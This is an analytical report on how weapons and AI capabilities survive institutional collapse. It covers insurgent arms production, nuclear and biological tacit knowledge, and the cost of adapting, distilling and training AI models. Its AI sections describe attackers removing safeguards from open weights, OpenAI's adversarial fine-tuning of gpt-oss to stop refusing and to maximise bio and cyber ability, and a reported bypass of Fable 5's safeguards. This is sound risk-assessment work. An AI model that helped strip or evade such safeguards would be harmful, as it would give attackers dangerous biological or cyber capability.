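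Each plant handled one stage of the work and sent the unfinished items to the next plant, which could be some distance away. A central office issued specifications, and inspectors checked the output against them, so that ammunition made in one town would fit weapons made in another. Plants also reported their production figures so the central office could forecast how much material it would need.

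Much of this resembles what an arms ministry does, and the Islamic State had some of the people for it. In *'IS' weapons production unprecedented*, von Hein interviews the director of Conflict Armament Research, who says most of the group's commanders were former Iraqi military or intelligence officers. The group also taxed and policed a large population. It therefore made weapons where one state had lost control, but it had itself taken over many of a state's jobs.

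HSToday, a security news site, quotes an Islamic State planning document that called for factories to give the group "independence from the monopoly of arms dealers". The group never achieved this. It bought nearly all of its chemicals in Turkey while the border was mostly open, often in bulk and repeatedly from the same suppliers. Most of its guns and cartridges were made in foreign factories and then captured or diverted. Local production added to these supplies and provided large quantities of the heavier ammunition that the group couldn't easily capture.

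The group's dependence on Turkey gave other governments a possible way to disrupt its weapons production. In June 2016, according to Conflict Armament Research's summary of its work, Turkey suspended national sales of a fertiliser that the group was using in bombs. The plants near Mosul were still producing mortar rounds four months later. This suggests that cutting off one product is unlikely to stop a large producer quickly. It doesn't prove that the suspension failed, because the group may have had stocks and the fertiliser was only one of many inputs.

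The factories stopped production because the group lost the land they stood on. The largest covered about 10,000 square metres, too large to hide from an advancing army. A Nigerian gunsmith who works in the bush and buries unfinished guns produces far less, but nobody has to defend the site. Large-scale production needs territory, so it is more vulnerable to a recovering state than small-scale production.

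### Printed guns in Myanmar

After Myanmar's army seized power in February 2021, the first resistance groups fought with slingshots and flintlock rifles, according to *2 years after coup, drones turning the tide for Myanmar's armed resistance*. Some then turned to 3D printers, which build objects in layers from a digital file.

The Diplomat (2025) puts the price of a suitable printer at about $300. The most common printed gun in the war is a small semi-automatic carbine whose design files and instructions anyone can find online. A group with a printer therefore doesn't need a gun to copy or a master gunsmith to consult. It still needs ammunition and someone competent to make and assemble the weapon.

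Of the weapons examples, these files are the most similar to published model weights, because both can be shared without being used up. Yet printed guns did not become standard among the resistance, which suggests that availability alone does not make a capability important.

Printed guns do not appear to have replaced factory-made weapons in Myanmar. The Jamestown Foundation's *Anti-Junta Rebels Resort to 3D-Printed Weapons in Myanmar* reports that only a few combat operations had involved them. Fighters used them mainly in hit-and-run attacks to capture factory-made weapons, which they preferred. Other insurgents have used craft weapons the same way. Hays and Jenzen-Jones recount that in 2004 a Chechen separatist killed two Russian officers with a locally made sub-machine gun and took their weapons.

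War on the Rocks, a website about military affairs, assesses the guns more favourably. It describes the newer designs as credible combat weapons that can be repaired in the field, and says they can sometimes replace factory-made guns in irregular wars. It may well be right about what the guns can do, but the Jamestown Foundation's account is more informative about whether fighters choose them when they have an alternative. Neither source reports what share of the resistance's arsenal is printed guns.

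The files for printed guns probably mattered most in the first year or two, then less as groups captured and bought better guns. But those supplies can fail. Frontier Myanmar's *'Hard to fight'* reports that ethnic armies in Shan State, under pressure from China, stopped supplying resistance groups in the centre of the country, leaving them short of guns and ammunition. Printed guns become attractive again then, and the files will still be available. They are a limited fallback, though, because they don't solve the ammunition shortage.

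Printing is likely to improve. UNIDIR's *Additive Manufacturing of Conventional Military Equipment* (2026) notes that armed forces are increasingly adopting it, which should make capable machines and people who know how to use them more common. Printed guns may not have been the most important weapons the resistance in Myanmar made, though they have attracted much of the foreign attention. The resistance also made land mines, mortars and armed drones, and some of its fighters thought drones could be decisive.

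### Could the world forget how to make nuclear weapons?

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi disputed the common claim that nuclear weapons cannot be uninvented. They argued that if designers stopped working and trained no successors, some of the necessary knowledge would die with them, and a later programme would have to reinvent part of it even if it had the old documents.

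MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that nuclear weapons design depends partly on tacit knowledge, which survives only while people use it and pass it on, so a long enough halt would destroy some of it. They called this uninvention only in a qualified sense, because people would still know that a bomb is possible and would still understand the physics.

MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed American weapons designers, who explained that their computer models were approximations and that it took years of experience to judge where a model might be wrong. They also looked at how long new programmes had taken. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs in 1945, but did not test its own until 1949. British scientists had worked on the American project, and Britain still took more than five years from its decision to build a bomb in January 1947 to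 its first test in October 1952. If written plans or a few experienced people were enough, one would expect copying to have been much faster than inventing.

These delays are compatible with tacit knowledge being important, but they don't measure how important it was, because both countries also had to produce plutonium. That meant finding uranium and building reactors and chemical plants, which would have taken years even if every designer had known exactly what to do.

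An American experiment challenges this more directly. In 1964 the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, one of the two main US weapons design centres, asked a very small team of new physics PhDs with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public information. By 1967 they had a design that the laboratory considered credible. This suggests that capable physicists can replace much of the lost design knowledge within a few years.

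The experiment was easier than a real programme in some ways. The team could describe a test and have experienced weapons scientists work out the likely result, and it never had to build anything. So the experiment weakens the claim that design knowledge would be hard to recover, but it leaves open how much manufacturing knowledge a country could lose.

The United States lost much of its knowledge of how to make a material code-named Fogbank, which it had last produced in the 1980s and needed again in the 2000s to refurbish some of its warheads. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that the responsible agency had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left. Restarting production caused delays and cost many millions of dollars.

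The agency eventually succeeded, with a large budget, working laboratories and some former staff still alive. This is good evidence that manufacturing knowledge can decay within a generation, even in the country that invented the weapon. It is also evidence that a rich state can recover it. MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument is therefore strongest as a claim about delay. A long halt would probably add years to a new programme, and the delay would be much longer for a group without a state's resources.

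### Why biological weapons programmes have struggled

Most known biological weapons programmes achieved less than their money and staff would suggest, even though such weapons don't require uranium or reactors. *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, examines why, using cases that include the Soviet and Iraqi programmes and that of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement.

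In the early 1990s, Aum had ample money, scientifically trained members and several years to work. Its attempts to use biological agents are not known to have made anyone seriously ill. It then turned to a chemical weapon and killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley attributes failures like the biological one partly to missing hands-on skills and partly to bad organisation. Leaders chose staff for loyalty, and secrecy stopped people from discussing problems with colleagues who might have solved them.

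The Soviet case is stronger evidence, because the Soviet Union had an enormous programme with many experienced scientists. It set up a plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, to produce a weapon that other Soviet plants had already developed. The new plant received written procedures, but it still needed specialists from the older sites and several years of work to start production. An outsider with only the documents would presumably have more difficulty.

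The most serious counterexample is the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001. The FBI concluded that one scientist at an army laboratory had prepared and sent them alone, though a review by the US National Academy of Sciences found that the scientific evidence by itself couldn't establish where the material in the letters had come from. If the FBI is right, a deadly attack doesn't require a large organisation, which weakens Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's point about organisation. But the scientist had spent decades working with anthrax in a well-equipped government laboratory, which supports her point about practical skill.

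Her evidence also comes mainly from programmes that ended decades ago. Companies now sell equipment and services that do some of the work that once required a skilled technician, and AI models may replace some of the advice that came from colleagues. Selection is also a problem, because historians can study failed or abandoned programmes more easily than successful secret ones. The old barriers may therefore be lower now, but they haven't necessarily gone, because someone who buys a service must still be able to tell whether the result is any good.

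### What happened to the Soviet Union's weapons scientists

After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, the state could no longer pay its weapons scientists. Western governments feared that they would sell their skills abroad, so they funded civilian research to keep the scientists at home.

Deborah Ball and Theodore Gerber surveyed 602 Russian physicists, chemists and biologists for *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005). About 20% said they would consider working for a year in a country such as North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq. Scientists who had received Western grants were less willing. An earlier survey by Valentin Tikhonov, *Russia's Nuclear and Missile Complex* (2001), covered workers in closed nuclear towns and missile centres. About one in seven of the nuclear specialists said they would like to work abroad.

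People's answers to an interviewer may differ a lot from what they do. Considering a job is easy, whereas taking one would have meant leaving home, learning to work in a strange country and perhaps breaking the law. But some scientists may have hidden their interest for fear of the security services. Not everyone in Ball and Gerber's survey had worked on weapons. The apparent effect of the grants is also uncertain, because scientists with good Western contacts were probably more likely to receive one and already less likely to want to work in North Korea.

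Few of the people with weapons knowledge are known to have tried to leave. In late 1992, Russian authorities stopped a group of missile specialists at a Moscow airport on their way to North Korea. North Korea's recruitment might have succeeded if the Russian state had broken down more completely. Russia was poor and disorganised, but it still had border guards and a security service, and most of its weapons laboratories stayed open.

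A scientist who left would have taken only part of a programme. Nuclear and biological weapons work involves many specialists, and if Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is right, each knows less alone than as part of an established team. One expert can still help a government that already has laboratories and staff, but would be much less useful to a militia that has neither.

### Why people can remake rifles but not guided missiles

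Hays and Jenzen-Jones found no evidence that any non-state armed group or individual could make a working guided anti-aircraft or anti-tank missile, though many of these groups make mortars, rockets and grenade launchers. The obstacle is probably that guided missiles need specialised components that no general-purpose shop sells. Demand can't explain the difference, because insurgents facing aircraft and tanks would badly want guided missiles.

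The ease of learning from mistakes probably matters just as much. A gunsmith can make a gun, fire it and see what went wrong within days and for little money. After enough attempts, the gunsmith has learned much of what a teacher would have passed on. A nuclear programme may need years to produce the material for a single test. People working on biological agents risk infecting themselves, and a failed attempt may not reveal its cause. Tacit knowledge is therefore a much smaller obstacle for weapons that people can test cheaply and often.

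An experienced teacher can shorten the process further. Between 1998 and 2001, former members of the Provisional IRA, an Irish republican armed group, trained the Colombian guerrilla group FARC. A former Colombian deputy defence minister called the result a "quantum leap" in FARC's use of explosives and said its home-made mortars became more accurate. But FARC already had workshops that could make mortars, and training alone would not have let those workshops produce a guided missile.

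Groups with workshops often make rounds for mortars and launchers, but rifle and pistol cartridges mostly come from factories, because they are so easy to buy that few people bother to make them. A local gun industry could therefore look self-sufficient for decades and still struggle if the cartridge trade stopped.

When a state breaks down but trade continues, people can keep replacing rifles, shotguns and simple mortars indefinitely. They cannot replace guided missiles or nuclear warheads, so any looted stock runs down unless another state supplies more. Biological weapons are harder to classify because skill is a bigger obstacle than materials, and new tools may reduce the skill required.

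## Adapting and rebuilding AI models without the original developer

Many people can alter a published AI model, but very few could train a comparable one from scratch. Training is the hardest step, and someone who has a model's weights already has the result. They need to repeat that step only to get a better model.

### Four activities and what they cost

Running a released model without modifying it takes hardware ranging from a $2,000 gaming GPU to a rack of accelerators, and renting the hardware can make this very cheap. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models on simulated cyberattacks that use up to 100 million tokens each. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that one such run costs about $46 with Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, also open-weight, compared with roughly $85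 with Anthropic's closed models.

Adapting a model means continuing its training on new examples to improve it at a chosen task or change its behavior. Standard methods need about 16 bytes of memory per weight, because the computer also has to track how each weight should change. A 32-billion-weight model that runs in 16 gigabytes at four bits per weight would need about 512 gigabytes to train this way, or seven 80-gigabyte accelerators. Kimi K3 would need about 560 of these accelerators, compared with 18 just to hold the model when running it. Users can avoid most of this memory use by leaving the original weights fixed and training a small adapter. Anyone with moderate skill can also remove the safeguards from open weights.

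Experts can improve a model a lot by adapting it. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, two months after GLM-5.2. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the new model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training", meaning further training of an existing model. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding known software flaws, ahead of the closed models Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Z.ai develops frontier models, so this result is closer to the upper limit of adaptation than to what a hobbyist could do.

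Distillation means training a usually smaller model on a larger one's answers. The answers contain worked solutions, so the smaller model can learn from relatively few of them. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues trained an existing 32-billion-weight model on 1,000 answers from a Google model and greatly improved its mathematics. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, which would cost about $14 at a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. A bigger project might use 100,000 answers of 5,000 tokens each, which would cost $2,200 at the $4.40 per million output tokens that *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* lists for GLM-5.2. These low prices depend on somebody else having already trained both the model that writes the answers and the model that learns from them.

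Training a new frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, costs far more. The estimates below combine Epoch AI's figures for the number of arithmetic operations in each training run with two assumptions: an H100 does 400 trillion useful operations a second, about 40% of its rated maximum, and it rents for $2 an hour.

| Model | Operations | H100-hours | H100s needed to finish in 90 days | Computing cost |
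|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 3.4 million | 1,600 | $7 million |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 46 million | 21,000 | $92 million |
| Grok 4 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 350 million | 160,000 | $690 million |

Epoch AI is confident in the first figure but calls the other two speculative. The costs exclude staff, data and failed experiments, so a newcomer would spend much more.

These costs fall over time. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, cites a projection that the cost of training a model to a fixed level of capability falls about a thousandfold in five years. Kembery also cites an estimate that training methods double in efficiency every 8.4 months, or about 140-fold in five years. Most of the remaining drop would presumably have to come from cheaper chips, so a long chip shortage would slow it considerably.

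### Which activities could continue

| What fails | Using | Adapting | Distilling | Training a frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The state, in one country | Yes, on imported or rented chips | Yes, on imported or rented chips | Yes, on imported or rented chips | Only in other countries |
| A regulator | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with fewer checks |
| A developer | Yes, from downloaded copies | Yes | Yes, from other models | Yes, by other developers |
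| Chip supply and power across much of the world | On surviving machines | Mostly small models | Mostly small models | Perhaps by a few governments or large companies |

When a developer fails, its training data and code usually become unavailable, so anyone who wants to repeat the training would have to assemble the data again. Nobody can query a closed model after its servers stop, but people can still use its saved answers for distillation.

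If chip production failed worldwide, frontier training would not necessarily end at once. In the earlier example, a stock of a million accelerators losing 9% a year still had about 389,000 after a decade. A GPT-5-sized run would need about one in eighteen of those chips for three months. A determined government might manage that if it could collect the chips in one place and power them, but a small group almost certainly could not.

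### How weights can carry know-how

Tacit knowledge used to be lost when the expert who had it left. But experts write some of it down informally when they explain a failed experiment or answer a beginner's question, and developers train models on vast amounts of such text. A user can then describe a problem to a model and get a likely diagnosis without knowing whom to ask or what to read. Anyone who copies the model's weights also copies its ability to diagnose these problems.

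OpenAI built a test called TroubleshootingBench to measure how well models find errors in laboratory procedures. Scientists with PhDs wrote down procedures that they had used and that were not available online. They introduced an error into a step and described what would go wrong, and the model had to find the cause. In another test, OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models.

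A model cannot give its user manual dexterity, and it can only work from what the user tells or shows it. The second limit is shrinking. Epoch AI tests models on photographs of partly assembled IKEA furniture, and the best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months. Open-weight models were about seven months behind.

In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), biologists at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, argue that people overestimate how much a lack of hands-on skill prevents biological misuse. They write that the simplest route requires only foundational laboratory skills. Their judgement deserves attention because it draws on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, but they did not base it on a measurement.

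The know-how for adapting models may persist in the same way. When GLM-5.2 came out, it had the top score on PostTrainBench, a test in which an AI agent must improve another model by further training. Someone without a machine-learning engineer could therefore get some of that skill from a downloaded model, though they would still need chips to do the training.

### OpenAI's worst-case study

Before publishing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it. Developers had typically reported how often an open model refused harmful requests, which is little evidence of what it can do after someone alters it. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore made altered versions themselves, using OpenAI's best internal training methods. One version no longer refused requests. They trained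 others to be as capable as possible in biology (with access to a web browser) or cybersecurity.

They assumed a skilled attacker with a computing budget of at least a million dollars who lacked the expertise and computing power to train such a model from scratch. By the estimate above, the computing for gpt-oss-120b itself cost around $7 million, so the richest attackers with seven-figure budgets could probably pay for it. Their larger obstacles are probably expertise, data and failed experiments.

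In biology, the altered model scored one point higher than o3, a closed OpenAI model, on a test of tacit knowledge, but lower on OpenAI's other tests. On four outside tests, it roughly matched o3. It generally outscored the other open-weight models, but often only slightly. For example, it scored about the same as Kimi K2 on tacit knowledge and averaged 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 on the outside tests. It was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

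The cybersecurity training achieved much less. Wallace and colleagues used 264 hacking puzzles that required the model to break into deliberately flawed software. Scores on professional-level puzzles rose only within the margin of error and stayed below o3's. No model, including o3, completed any of the harder simulated network attacks without hints. Training on successful solutions from a precursor to o3, a form of distillation, didn't help either.

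Most of the failures were not specific to hacking. The model wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools and gave up too early. Repeated attempts could partly make up for this, but Wallace and colleagues estimated that a 75% success rate on the professional puzzles would take 367 attempts at each one. An attacker searching public code in private might accept that many attempts, but hundreds of failures on a live system would probably attract attention.

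OpenAI concluded that the release added little to the risk from existing models and other technology. The comparison probably exaggerated gpt-oss's capabilities relative to other open-weight models, because Wallace and colleagues did not give those models the same training. But a determined attacker might have better data or tools, so the researchers may have underestimated the model's maximum capabilities. OpenAI also had an interest in the result. It brought in outside reviewers, including METR, but METR (2025) examined the method and did not judge whether OpenAI should publish the weights.

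Wallace and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in relying on marginal risk. A series of releases can reach a dangerous level of capability even if each is only slightly more capable than the last.

The cybersecurity result is now out of date. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working exploits before users received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 per release. GLM-5.3's improvement over GLM-5.2 suggests that further training can substantially raise hacking ability once the base model is good enough at long tasks. OpenAI's failure to achieve this in 2025 may have reflected the base model it used more than the limits of adaptation in general.

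### Whether models help novices

Test scores don't show whether an inexperienced person could make use of a model. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best laboratory evidence on this question. In the study, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus. Half could use the internet but no AI, and the others could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters.

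Only four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) finished all three core tasks, a result that shows no benefit from AI but can't rule one out. The AI group did better on some intermediate measures and was ahead at 21 of 22 recorded steps. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

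*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) analysed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models had often given wrong advice. This is another possible explanation for the null result, besides the obvious one that the novices lacked hands-on skill. Models from 2026 advised more accurately, so the null result is weaker evidence about current models than about those of mid-2025. Showing that better advice leads to more finished work would still take another laboratory trial.

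Novices gain much more in tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology questions and design problems. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they outscored experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison may favor the novices. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, which suggests that the novices' involvement lowered performance.

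Company trials of planning tasks have also found gains. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a 2.53-fold improvement with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) gives a 1.82-fold improvement for the same model, probably from a different task. Two 2024 trials listed in the first paper found no significant effect.

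The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the company Reflection, describes a trial that measured marginal risk directly. In it, 20 novices planned a biological task with either Reflection's new Beam model or Kimi K3, which was already public. The report concludes that neither model materially helps novices. The trial can't support that conclusion, because 20 people are too few to rule out a sizeable effect and the result was not statistically significant. The comparison is more useful for checking whether Beam is far riskier than what people could already download.

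People with some training in biology may also be a greater concern than novices. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that those with basic university training may benefit more from AI because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior experience changed the benefit in their cell-culture task, but nearly all their participants had very little experience.

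Overall, the evidence suggests that models now give novices a large advantage in planning and a smaller, uncertain one in laboratory work. Forecasters surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* thought that a fivefold benefit in a repeat of the laboratory trial would correspond to a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. No laboratory trial has found an effect that large. But such trials are slow, and METR notes that they often don't fit into commercial release cycles. Hong and colleagues finished their laboratory work in August 2025 and published in February 2026, when newer models were already available.

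Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) mentions a New York Times report that Boko Haram uses AI, mostly closed models, to plan attacks. If the operators of those models cut the group off, it could switch to an open model, which would probably be only months behind the closed ones.

### How far open models trail closed ones

AISI estimated in July 2026 that open-weight models trailed closed ones in cyber capability by four to seven months, down from six to ten months in most of 2025. This roughly matches the Epoch AI estimates given earlier, of a gap of four months overall in May and six to seven months in cyber capability in October.

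The range in AISI's estimate comes from two kinds of test. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before GLM-5.2. AISI trusts the second comparison less because it has fewer tests of that kind. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, also rated the model's cyber capability on a par with that of Opus 4.6, but rated its overall capability on a par with that of GPT-5.2, which was six months old.

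These lags are approximate. Epoch AI's average gap of four months corresponds to 8 points on its capability index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, yet OpenAI released those two models more than eight months apart. Closed models advance in jumps, so the measured lag depends partly on the date of measurement. The lags are also measured only from public release, and leading companies have more capable models they haven't released.

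AISI describes the lag as preparation time. Defenders with access to the best closed models can use them to find and fix flaws before a similar capability becomes available without safeguards. They currently have an estimated four to seven months, which is short for an organisation that takes a year to replace a computer system.

### How a released model ages

A released model keeps its original capabilities as long as there is working hardware to run it, but it can fall behind newer models. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. When gpt-oss-120b came out in August 2025, it scored about 141, which was 9 points below GPT-5, released the same week. By April 2026 it was almost 19 points below GPT-5.5 Pro.

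Whether that matters to an attacker depends on the target. Suppose a model can exploit 100 flaws in widely used software, and defenders fix 10% of the remaining ones each month. If nobody introduces new flaws, the number left after t months is

100 × 0.9ᵗ.

About 28 of the 100 flaws would remain after a year and 8 after two years. The model would still be as good at exploiting all 100, but few computers would have them.

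New versions of software bring new flaws, and an old model will be able to exploit some of them. Epoch AI's Firefox result illustrates this. An individual exploit loses most of its value once users install the update, but the next set of fixes gives the model new material for exploits, so its ability to make them stays useful longer than any one exploit.

Biological advice probably becomes outdated even more slowly. Correct information about a known disease can remain dangerous for decades because nobody can patch a human body like a browser. Its value to an attacker falls mainly if vaccines, treatments or controls on materials improve. A model's errors also persist unless somebody corrects them with further training, so an attacker with an old model might get the same wrong advice that held back the novices in 2025.

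### If defence stops too

In the example of the 100 flaws, suppose the people fixing them stop after six months. About 53 flaws would remain, and the model could exploit them for as long as the software stayed in use. An old model could then be more useful to an attacker than a newer one used against good defences.

The collapse of a single state would not usually stop software repairs, because most of the work happens elsewhere. A phone in a country without a government can still download an update. Local organisations would be more vulnerable, since a hospital that has lost its technical staff may not install updates or notice an intrusion. Even working hospitals are slow to adapt. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Papadatos, a critic of open release, says that hospitals can't change tactics in a week as ransomware crews can.

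If the leading closed developers failed, defenders would lose their early access to the best models and the time it gives them to prepare. Attackers and defenders would then have much the same open models. Defenders could still download and adapt these models. Hugging Face, for example, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. But defenders have to install each fix on every machine, because an attacker can get in through a single one they missed.

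If AI progress ended, released models would also stop falling behind. An open model that was four months behind the frontier when everybody stopped large-scale training would permanently stay close to the best available. Small groups could still adapt it and might improve it for particular tasks.

A worldwide failure of chips and power would also hurt cyberattackers. Computers without electricity can't be hacked, and ransomware needs victims who are able to pay. Biological attacks depend less on the victims' technology. People would still be vulnerable to disease, with fewer working laboratories to identify an outbreak and fewer factories to make vaccines. An attacker would also have trouble getting equipment and materials, but could still consult a small model on a laptop or advice saved before the failure.

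## Which AI controls depend on a working institution

Most controls on AI models work only while somebody keeps operating them. When that stops, users may keep or lose access, depending on the control. People who have a model can keep using it if nobody enforces its licence, but customers of a hosted model lose access if the company hosting it closes. Developers can also build some controls into the weights before release, and these need no enforcement afterwards.

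| Control | Who must act | How often | What happens if they stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence terms | The developer and the courts | At each breach | The capability stays available |
| Moderation by hosts | The hosting company | At each upload or complaint | The capability stays available and is easier to find |
| Export controls on weights | Licensing officials and investigators | At each transfer | The capability stays available |
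| Export controls on chips | Licensing officials, customs and investigators | At each sale | The capability stays available and more people can run large models |
| Hosted access | The operator | Continuously | The capability shuts off, unless the weights leak |
| Chips that need authorisation | A licensing body | Perhaps weekly | The capability shuts off on those chips |
| Filtered training data | The developer | Once, before release | Nothing changes for that model |

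The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* sorts safeguards into those inside the model, those in software around it, and those in procedures such as audits and identity checks. Users of a published model can switch off the software, and the procedures need people to carry them out. Tse and colleagues had to adapt an earlier framework for frontier AI because many of its protocols assumed that the developer would keep control of the model.

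### Hosted access and what happens to closed weights

A hosted model becomes unavailable to everyone when its operator stops paying for servers and staff. The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 was just as complete, although Anthropic was healthy. The government gave no details of its security concern in its letter. Anthropic understood the concern to be about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, and said the technique had revealed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find.

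Cody (2026) argues in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* that the government's reversal showed how hard the restriction was to sustain while comparable capabilities were available elsewhere. That may partly explain the reversal, but the government also got new promises from Anthropic in return. Shutting off one hosted model removes a capability only if no other model offers it.

The safeguards on a hosted model could lapse while the model is still running. An operator short of money might well lay off the people who investigate misuse before turning off the servers that earn its income. Its automatic filters would keep working, but nobody would fix them when users found a way around them.

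When an operator closes, the weights are still on its disks. Staff who are no longer paid may leave, as the guards of arms depots did, and anyone with access could copy the weights onto a single hard drive.

A legal sale of a model's weights may be more likely than a theft. The person winding up a bankrupt company has to raise money for its creditors, and the weights could be its most valuable asset. When the genetic-testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025, a court let it sell its customers' genetic data to a non-profit led by the company's founder. The buyer of an AI model might run it as carefully as the developer had, or might drop the safeguards or publish the weights. A court could forbid the sale, or the developer could delete the weights before closing, but someone would have to act while the company was failing.

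Stolen weights would probably spread more slowly than published ones. A spy agency or criminal gang would lose its advantage over others by sharing a stolen model, and might lack the developer's private software for running it. But someone with access might still post the weights publicly, as happened with Meta's first LLaMA model soon after Meta shared it with approved researchers.

### Licence terms and moderation by hosts

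To enforce a licence, a developer has to discover that someone has broken it, identify the person and persuade a court to act. This is difficult when the model runs on a private machine. Meta's ban on military use apparently failed to stop Chinese military researchers from using its model. If the developer goes bankrupt, whoever buys its legal rights may see no profit in suing.

Some developers give up most of this control when they release a model. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use as long as people keep the copyright notice. The law is also unsettled on whether copyright protects model weights. If it doesn't, a licence might bind only the people who agreed to it, and not someone who got the file from a friend.

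Licences influence organisations that have lawyers and a reputation to lose. A bank is unlikely to build a product on a model whose licence forbids it. But the people most inclined to obey a licence are among the least likely to use a model for a serious crime.

Moderation by hosting companies affects more people, because it determines what they can easily find. It needs constant work, since users upload deleted models again. It also depends on institutions other than the host. Payment processors, for example, helped force Civitai to ban models of real people. If a host's moderators stopped working while the site stayed open, banned models would soon return. The UK AI Security Institute suggests that a developer who withdraws a harmful model also offer a safer replacement, which would make the old one obsolete sooner.

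Some American proposals would make moderation a legal duty by holding companies liable for hosting Chinese models. According to an article in Lawfare, a website about law and national security, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said sanctions are "on the table". Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter warning against broad restrictions on open models. Liability would give American hosts a strong reason to remove a model for as long as American courts could punish them, but a host in another country might ignore the law.

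### Export controls on weights

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* explains that the rule would have extended American export controls from chips to model weights. Companies would have needed a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Epoch AI estimates given earlier put Grok 4 above this threshold and GPT-5 slightly below it. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

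This decision had a limited effect on open release, because the rule exempted open-weight models. The rule's main effect on weights would have been to reduce the risk of theft, since companies would have needed permission to keep a powerful closed model in many foreign data centres.

Extending such a rule to open-weight models would be difficult. Another Just Security article argues that developers would have to check the identity of everyone who downloaded a model, which would destroy "the core of open access" and do little about domestic misuse. American courts might also object, because the US constitution protects speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, says it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but recommends including free-speech protections in any licensing scheme.

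China's government could act more easily. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. These are part of a revision that, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026), would add 14 technologies to a list of banned exports and 26 to a list of restricted ones. The draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data. According to PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026), it could also restrict exports of models with at least 2 trillion weights or certain world-leading capabilities. Kimi K3 has more than 2 trillion weights.

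AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft excludes access through websites, apps and other hosted services. This is almost the reverse of the American order of June 2026, which restricted foreigners' use of hosted models. The exclusion makes sense if the aim is to sell AI services abroad while keeping control of the technology. The controls would not cover technology already public through open releases, so they would not affect the Kimi K3 weights people have downloaded. The commerce ministry promised simplified licensing for future open-source exports.

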